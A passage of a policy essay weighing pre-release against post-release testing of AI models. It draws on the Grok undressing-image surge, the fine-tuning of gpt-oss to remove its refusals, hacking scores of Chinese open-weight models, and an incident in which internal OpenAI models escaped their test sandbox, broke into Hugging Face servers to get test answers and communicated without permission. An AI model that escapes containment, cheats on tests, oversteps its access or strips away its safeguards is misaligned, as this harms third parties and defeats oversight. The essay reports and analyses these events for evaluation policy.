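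The formula also assumes a steady rate of harm, but real rates can jump. On 24 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network X could have the chatbot Grok edit images posted there, according to the timeline in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*. Users did not need the original poster's permission. They began asking Grok to undress the people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

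Requests to Grok rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had generated of him in a bikini. The New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Several outside groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. They included the Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse; and AI Forensics, which investigates platforms' algorithms. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

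| Who estimated | Period | What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 41% of all images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Just over 3 million, or 65%, including about 23,000 of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% of a sample of over 20,000 |
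| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

These figures are similar in scale, but none is a count of the real people whom users digitally undressed without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edited photographs with pictures Grok made from text alone. The estimate for children rests on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

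Outsiders noticed the problem within days. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on 31 December Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching. By 2 January, French prosecutors had promised an investigation and India's IT ministry had demanded that X act.

X first restricted the feature on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) by limiting image creation to paying users. On 14 January it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. The restrictions had a large effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire. But Grok's own app and website continued to produce explicit pictures.

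On X, 21 days passed between the announcement and the block. Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day at the peak, by the Times' lower estimate. If X had acted at the end of 2 January instead of 8 January, it could have prevented up to 1.2 million of them.

The repair did not help people whose pictures were already circulating. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports CCDH's finding that 29 of the 101 images of children in its sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January. People may have copied images before X deleted them, and neither X nor the people shown can find every copy.

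### Whether an earlier test would have stopped it

An outside evaluator would almost certainly have found this flaw before launch, because anyone could expose it with a plain request. One person who worked on Grok's image generator estimated that since the spring of 2025 it had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. At that rate, two attempts have a 99% chance of exposing the problem.

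A researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat had already spotted the flaw more than seven months before the editing feature launched. On 6 May 2025, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that users could reply to a woman's photo with a request to undress her and get back a picture of her in a bikini or lingerie. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted that Grok then began to refuse such requests. But in June a post on X about the same behaviour drew over 27 million views, so the refusals either didn't last or didn't cover enough phrasings.

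Siddiqui and colleagues reported that X's safety teams had also repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They reported that xAI, the company that makes Grok, had two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025 and had deliberately loosened its limits on sexual material to attract users. Musk blamed "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said sometimes produced unexpected results that the company fixed immediately. That explanation does not fit well with the simple requests Maiberg described.

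If the window is counted from Maiberg's report, it lasted 253 days. Public testing had found the flaw by the first day, so nearly all of the delay was t₂, the time after discovery. Another warning from a contracted evaluator in December would probably have met the same response as the earlier ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to assess a new function that critically changes their risks before they deploy it. The European Commission announced on 26 January that it would examine whether X had done so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X wrote those reports itself. An outside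 test could have prevented the harm if the evaluator or a regulator had been able to delay the launch because of the results, or perhaps if the threat of published results had worried X more than the press reports did.

Official action was slow. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the people shown had not consented. The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in December 2026, eleven months after the surge of these images.

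### What only use can reveal

Defenders of public testing fairly point out that tests before release also miss a great deal. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, accept that testing a safeguarded model gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Every release therefore opens an exposure window for some flaws, whatever evaluators did beforehand.

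This shows that testing after release is necessary, which few people dispute, but it is weaker evidence that earlier testing is dispensable, since an evaluator can be useful without finding every bypass. Bowen and colleagues also want developers to test a helpful-only version of the model. If that version can't help with an attack on a hospital network, an undiscovered bypass matters much less. In the formula, this test measures s before anyone knows r. If it reveals a serious danger, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or restrict access without first knowing which bypass will defeat them.

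A stronger reply is that some harms don't exist until many people have used a model for a long time. Emotional reliance is the clearest case, because it develops over weeks without any single answer being wrong. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Even this modest study took longer than most evaluators get before a launch.

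In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is about 1.2 million of 800 million users. If 400 testers resembled ordinary users, there would be a 45% chance that the group included at least one such person in a given week. And testers don't resemble ordinary users, because they are at work and know that the conversation will end.

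OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests after seeing the problem in use. Similarly, user complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update exposed a gap in the launch tests. A developer can test for this kind of harm only after somebody has described it, and the first description usually has to come from use.

OpenAI has built a general policy, called iterative deployment, on this idea. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that no laboratory can predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so developers have to learn from real use. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected a sudden jump to very powerful AI and therefore treated early models such as GPT-2 with great caution. The company now expects a series of gradually more capable systems, in which the lessons from each make the next one safer and society has time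 to adapt.

The argument works well for flaws like the common one, which produces many small failures to learn from. It holds only if those failures are survivable and the next model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to apply. Developers may learn of the catastrophic flaw only when it causes the million units of harm. Iterative deployment can also include early testing. OpenAI's simulated deployments use recent conversations from one release to test the next, by replaying them with the unreleased model.

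Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, and the dangerous part may be a link that the fraudster adds later. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters, and that testing a model by itself can't establish that it is safe.

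*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a different kind of harm. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and an evaluator can measure that gap before release. The worst damage comes later, if a court uses the software for its transcripts and the mistakes enter the official record. The developer of a general-purpose model may not foresee that use.

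The Grok case partly supports this argument. A tool that edits photographs in private can also do harm, but X combined Grok's image editing with a public reply button, a huge audience and an owner who advertised it. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that no other image-altering service worked the same way. An evaluator with access only to the model would have found that it undressed people in photographs, but could easily have missed how fast the pictures would spread.

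Yet X knew that setting before the launch, because it had designed it. When the developer controls how people will use a model, the argument from context is a reason to give early testers the whole product. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose early testing by outsiders, and they recommend that third parties lead red-teaming to give early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do. Their argument is weaker for dangers that depend less on context. The harm in a persuasive email depends almost entirely on its use, but working instructions for a pathogen are dangerous in most hands, and an expert can recognise them without knowing who asked.

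### The parallel with medicines

Medicine has long combined tests before release with surveillance afterwards. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments for a median of 11.7 years after approval. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and public safety notices from the FDA.

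Of the 222 products, 71 (32%) were withdrawn or received a boxed warning or safety notice after approval. There were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety notices, or 123 events in all. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years.

Clinical trials are far longer and more demanding than any test of a frontier model, yet they had missed these problems, partly because rare side effects may not appear in a limited number of patients. A trial with 1,000 patients has less than a 10% chance of including anyone who suffers a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Trials also tend to leave out people with several illnesses, who then take the drug once it is on sale. Monitoring after release is therefore essential, and on this point the comparison with drugs supports the defenders of public testing.

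Drug trials are still widely accepted as necessary despite the 32% figure. Only 3 of the 222 products, or 1.4%, later left the market for safety reasons, which shows what the trials achieved. Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved, in some cases because the trials expose a danger that surveillance could have discovered only in patients.

Downing and colleagues also found that safety events were about twice as common among products approved close to the agency's deadline, and among those that got accelerated approval on preliminary evidence. But they were less common among products that the agency reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because those had the clearest evidence. A short review is therefore not a bad sign in itself, though a review rushed to meet a deadline may be.

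Two differences limit the comparison with drugs. First, a developer can change a hosted model within days, while a drug company can't alter a molecule that patients have already taken, so surveillance can achieve more for hosted AI. But the typical drug problem takes 4.2 years to surface, which is longer than most frontier models stay in use. A harm that took that long would appear after the developer had replaced the model, perhaps with several successors that share the flaw. Second, misuse of Grok became more frequent because someone had posted instructions for it, which doesn't happen with a drug's side effects.

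### Releases that a test can stop

A regulator can refuse a drug that fails its trials, and a developer can decide not to launch a model. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

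The public was never exposed to those flaws. This meant a delay of some weeks, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Testing after release could not have achieved the same result. A developer can withdraw a hosted model once people complain, but by then someone has already encountered the flaw.

OpenAI based this decision on its own tests, so the case supports testing before release more than it supports giving outsiders access. A developer that looks for problems and acts on them gains less from an outside evaluator than one that doesn't. By contrast, X launched the feature that made Grok's flaw so destructive after staff, journalists and users had all described the flaw. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) adds that technical experts and campaigners had warned the White House that Grok's protections fell below industry norms. X had already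 restricted the feature by 22 January, when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates products for families, called Grok's risk unacceptable in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). An evaluator with early access and some power over the launch date would have helped most at a company like X, but such companies are also the least likely to invite one.

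## Open-weight models and the impossibility of recall

X could stop Grok from editing photographs because the company controlled the computers that Grok ran on. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters) gives up that control over every downloaded copy, which is the basis of a second objection to relying on testing after release.

### What a developer can still change

When a tester reports a flaw in a hosted model, the developer can respond in several ways. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that publishing the weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, update safeguards, control access or withdraw the model.

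| Remedy | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Every user gets the new version | Only people who choose to install the new version get it |
| Filter prompts and answers | Covers all traffic | Covers only services that install the filter |
| Ban an account | Cuts the user off, at least until they open another | There is no account to ban |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all use | Removes the official download page, while existing copies keep working |

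A licence can forbid some uses of an open-weight model, but it restrains only people who expect the developer to find them and enforce it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes a restrictive licence for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These limits matter less for accidents than for misuse. If an open-weight medical assistant gives wrong doses, a hospital will want the repaired version and install it. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting services, which can add filters and close accounts. But somebody who downloaded the model to write malicious software has no reason to install a repaired version.

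Once a model's weights are public, outside testing can improve the next release and help other people defend themselves against this one, but it can't remove a flaw from the copies of anyone who wants to keep it. People remain exposed to those copies indefinitely, so even if the public found a dangerous ability within an hour of release, independent access before release would still have been almost as valuable.

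### Safeguards that users can train away

A model learns to refuse requests in training, and more training can undo this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers rewarded their company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its score on a difficult science test held up.

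CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how well the Chinese model resisted attempts to trick it with prompts. It likewise warned that people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

A developer about to publish weights therefore learns little from a high refusal rate. It has to judge what the model can do without safeguards, and what the model could do after someone with money and skill trains it further.

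### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

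According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these tests were meant to determine whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, OpenAI's threshold for serious concern, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

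The biology training improved the model's results considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3, its own hosted model, to be below High.

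SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. No model could complete an attack on the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker who searches published code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

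OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights. The outside reviewers could influence that decision because they saw the work beforehand. A laboratory with enough money could have repeated the experiment the day after release, but a worse result would have come too late to affect the decision.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and left out some skills, and that their tools for the model were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got better performance from it. They also acknowledge that they did not retrain the rival open models. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, since retraining would have improved its rivals too.

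### How much further training can add

Results from two Chinese models have since shown that the gain in hacking is not always small. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

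According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It scored 90.5% on a hacking test before Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

In both cases the starting model's weights were already public. Another organisation with similar resources could have trained the same model in the same direction without telling anyone. Few have the money, data and staff of Z.ai or Moonshot, so this doesn't mean an ordinary criminal could. But a worst-case test covers only the budget and methods its designers assume, while the weights stay available as computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Even a good test before release can therefore become out of date, which limits pre-release access as well as testing after release.

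### The twelve days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to the public on 23 October 2026 through its apps and its API, which lets other people's software query the model. It published the weights on 4 November. For the twelve days in between, the model was available only as a hosted service, and Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. A developer that releases a model in this order gives the public a chance to test it before the weights are published, which nobody can reverse.

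Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the hacking score from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share of the test that the model missed, but it still did far better than Kimi K3. If the score is a success rate, and a second try at each task works as often as a first, an attacker who tried twice would succeed 96% of the time, which would more than make up for the cut.

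The gpt-oss work gives another reason for caution about relying on data removal. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology material in that model's early training. When Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without the same reduction, they found no substantial difference in biology. Moonshot's removal did have a measurable effect, but the cost of training the missing skill back in matters more.

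Outsiders could not easily have answered that question in the twelve days. Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. That is right about the 90.5%, which belongs to a version the public never received, but too strong for the 81%, since anyone with an API account could run hacking tests on the hosted model, look for ways around its refusals and compare it with rivals. An ordinary account does not, however, let a tester retrain the model or read its activations.

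Outside institutes published an assessment of Moonshot's previous release, Kimi K3, in such an interval. The model became available on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. It also made no effective attempt to refuse.

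The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In one of those tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. Moonshot published the weights as planned. The findings on the model's abilities were fairly reassuring, so we can't tell from this case whether alarming findings would have stopped the release.

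No government institute seems to have published a test of K3.1 Pro during its twelve days. If one had done so and confirmed the 81%, Moonshot would have learned nothing new, because it already knew that figure when it decided to publish the weights. The company would have been more likely to change its decision if a test had found a danger it had not measured, or had proved that a small amount of training restored the lost skill. Even then, the outsiders could only have tried to persuade it. Moonshot had been willing to give up almost ten points, which suggests it might have listened, but it had also promised customers a date.

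### Outside testing of Chinese open-weight models

Disclosure varies between developers and between one developer's releases. OpenAI described both SecureBio's tests and the outside review of gpt-oss. For GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking or safeguards. Two months later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It also said that selected security partners would get access in controlled settings.

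| Model | Public access | Weights | Testing reported before the weights | Government tests after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June | No results from Z.ai on hacking or safeguards | CAISI, 8 July |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July | UK AISI planned a further test |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Z.ai and vetted security partners | CAISI, 17 September; Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October |
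| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | Moonshot's own hacking test | None known |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but on ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to build an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2 through instructions hidden in emails or documents.

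GLM-5.3's weights were released on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), and the published findings came over the next nine weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes CAISI's judgement that the model was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

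Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in that result. But the more important finding, the model's skill at hacking, doesn't depend on Anthropic. Z.ai reported it at launch, and two government institutes then confirmed it.

The two-week delay evidently did not produce lasting safeguards, and users could have removed better ones anyway. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were released. The delay was more useful for giving defenders time to repair vulnerabilities, since no copy of the model can exploit a vulnerability that has been repaired. Z.ai credited its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 software vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel.

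Testing after release helps defenders in the same way. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model and estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Organisations can use that gap to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used Claude Mythos Preview during its restricted release to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models of similar ability became widely available.

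These tests made limited use of the access that open weights give. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but did not test a version with the refusals trained out. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Neither published a test like OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss, although the public weights made one possible.

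### What testers gain from open weights

Supporters of open release can fairly answer that such deep access, with no time limit, allows better research. UK AISI says that part of its work on model transparency requires the weights. A contracted evaluator with black-box access for a week can't do this kind of research.

Open weights also make results easier to check, because a developer can change or retire a hosted model but can't alter or recall a downloaded copy. CAISI used GLM-5.2's weights to reproduce two of Z.ai's own benchmark results before running its other tests.

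Researchers can apply what they learn from one model to later ones, particularly when a developer builds one directly on another. Anyone who had studied the internals of GLM-5.2 in June had a head start on GLM-5.3 in August. Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help.

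This reply holds when the aim is to understand a kind of model, check a developer's claims or improve the next release. It also depends on people doing the work, and they don't study all open models equally. CAISI found that a month after release, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. Size is another obstacle. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary computer.

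The deep testing that open weights allow after release is a weak reason to skip testing before release, because a developer can give evaluators the same depth of access earlier. The risk that an evaluator might reconstruct the model hardly matters to a company that will publish the weights in two weeks. White-box access before release therefore poses unusually little risk to the developer of an open-weight model. It is also unusually valuable, because it comes before the developer decides whether to publish the weights, which can't be made private again afterward.

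### When the added risk is small

The other main reply concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. Let R(x) be the risk when the best openly available model has ability x. If the best existing open model has ability x₀ and a new one has ability x₁, the new release adds

R(max(x₀, x₁)) − R(x₀)

The added risk is zero if the new model is no more capable than the old one. Recall then matters little, because an attacker who lost the new model could use the old one. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because it could not intervene after release, and it judged the added risk to be small.

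An open release has to be compared with models that attackers can use without safeguards. If a hosted model's filters and account bans stop most attackers, its availability doesn't make an open release of equal ability harmless. Ease of use also matters, since a slightly weaker model that runs on cheap hardware may help more people do harm than a stronger one that needs a data centre.

This reply applies much less well to GLM-5.3 than to gpt-oss. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* counters that the alarm may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to run its own code in any ExploitBench task. But a weaker model's failure is little evidence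 about the model Brockman had in mind.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on some test, that a score of 60 indicates serious danger, and that each new release scores 3 points higher than the last. Each developer adds little, but the seventh release scores 61 and crosses the threshold. Wallace and colleagues raise this possibility and advise developers to consider a release's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

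The marginal argument can be sound for a particular model, but someone has to measure x₁ before the weights are released. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, testing the model with its refusals removed and having outside reviewers examine the method. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's independent estimate came 22 days after the weights became public.

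## Model versions that outside testers never see

The third objection to relying on testing after release is that the public never receives the riskiest versions of a model. Anyone with enough hardware could test GLM-5.2 once Z.ai had published it, but developers also make many versions of their models that they keep inside the company. Some of these are more dangerous than the version that goes on sale, which has the most safeguards.

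OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classes GPT-5.6 Sol as High capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry. It describes the safeguards OpenAI built for the 9 July launch as the company's most robust yet. The public can test Sol only with those safeguards in place.

| Version | Why it can be more dangerous | Outsiders who usually test it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Answers requests that the released model refuses | Some contracted evaluators |
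| Intermediate checkpoint | May be better at a dangerous task than the final model, or show behaviour that later training hides | A few contracted evaluators, mostly late in training |
| Internal-only model | May be more capable than any public model, and often runs without the public safeguards | None, unless the developer invites them |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team noticed and stopped an AI agent that had broken into the company's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with their refusals reduced.

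OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in which models got out of their isolated test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, though no person had told them to do any of this. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model of similar size that OpenAI used only internally.

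OpenAI never intended to release the research model and deactivated it after the incident. Testing after release therefore could not have protected against this danger, however many people were willing to take part. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, later investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. They could do so only because OpenAI gave them access, and by then the harm had happened.

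The public could use Sol from 9 July, two days before the models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but the public version ran with different instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test, and found that ChatGPT's set-up could make this over 100 times less common. If a model did this in one of every 200 runs in the internal set-up, a tester would need about 600 runs there to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and at least 60,000 runs in ChatGPT's set-up. The tester would also need the right kind of task. The agents behind the incident used a great deal of computation, mostly on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and few people would pay to run such a test on a public product.

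Contracted evaluators had detected part of the problem. METR found in June that Sol tried to cheat more often than any other publicly tested model. The Decoder saw the incident as a continuation of this behavior, since the models again looked for the solutions instead of doing the work. METR's finding was a warning about Sol, but its evaluation did not cover the research model.

Apollo Research looked for scheming in Sol, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, the result, dated 9 July, was no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The incident doesn't disprove this, because a model that breaks into a server for test answers may be cheating without any longer-term plan. But it shows that the public can learn little about what else is running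 inside the company from a reassuring result on one model and one danger.

OpenAI's staff also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how extensive that communication was or what it meant. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Part of the danger therefore came from how OpenAI supervised its models, which nobody can discover by testing only the model.

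Fortune (2026) criticised how much the public has to trust developers to report such incidents. In this case, Hugging Face had noticed the attack independently. Outsiders are less likely to learn about an incident that harms only the developer, or one that nobody detects.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several new research models that it did not intend to release, including the one behind the incident.

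Keeping a model internal denies access to people who would misuse it, but also to unaffiliated testers. The model can still be dangerous, as Hugging Face learned. If developers keep more of their strongest models internal, testing after release will cover a smaller share of the danger.

Unreleased models can also produce knowledge that affects people who have never used them. During the July tests, OpenAI's models found previously unknown vulnerabilities in another company's software. OpenAI reported the vulnerabilities to that company so it could fix them.

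Some secrecy makes sense in such cases, because publishing the details could help attackers before anyone fixes the software. But if an unreleased model found a much more serious weakness, the public might learn of it only when the developer chose to announce it, and a less careful developer might say nothing. A government institute with access to the model might give a warning, which unaffiliated testers could not do.

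### Why testing shortly before release misses them too

Much of this also counts against ordinary pre-release testing. An evaluator who receives a near-final checkpoint two weeks before launch learns little about the model's earlier months inside the company, and nothing about models that have no launch date. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025, a year and a half before the Hugging Face incident.

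METR compared testing before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work well because the main danger is to the customer, who is safe until the product goes on sale. A powerful AI model can endanger other people before then. Outsiders can steal its parameters, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, perhaps while still in training. Theft is particularly hard to rule out, because a developer can end the other two risks by switching the model off, but someone can still steal the stored parameters.

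METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked them to forecast what their next models could do, secure model parameters before building stronger models, and disclose how they manage the risks of models they haven't released. It still wanted them to test before release, which it considered probably necessary but not sufficient.

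The Hugging Face incident supports METR's general point that a model can harm outsiders during internal use. It is weaker evidence for the worst outcomes METR described, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, because these models were trying to get test answers. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. This is clearly true of the research model, because OpenAI had no plans to launch it and so no one would have tested it before a launch.

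### Assessing how a developer trains a model

Six days before the models broke into Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed that outsiders examine the training process as well as the finished model. Apollo's main concern is scheming. It reasons that a scheming model can escape detection in its final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its testers cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations.

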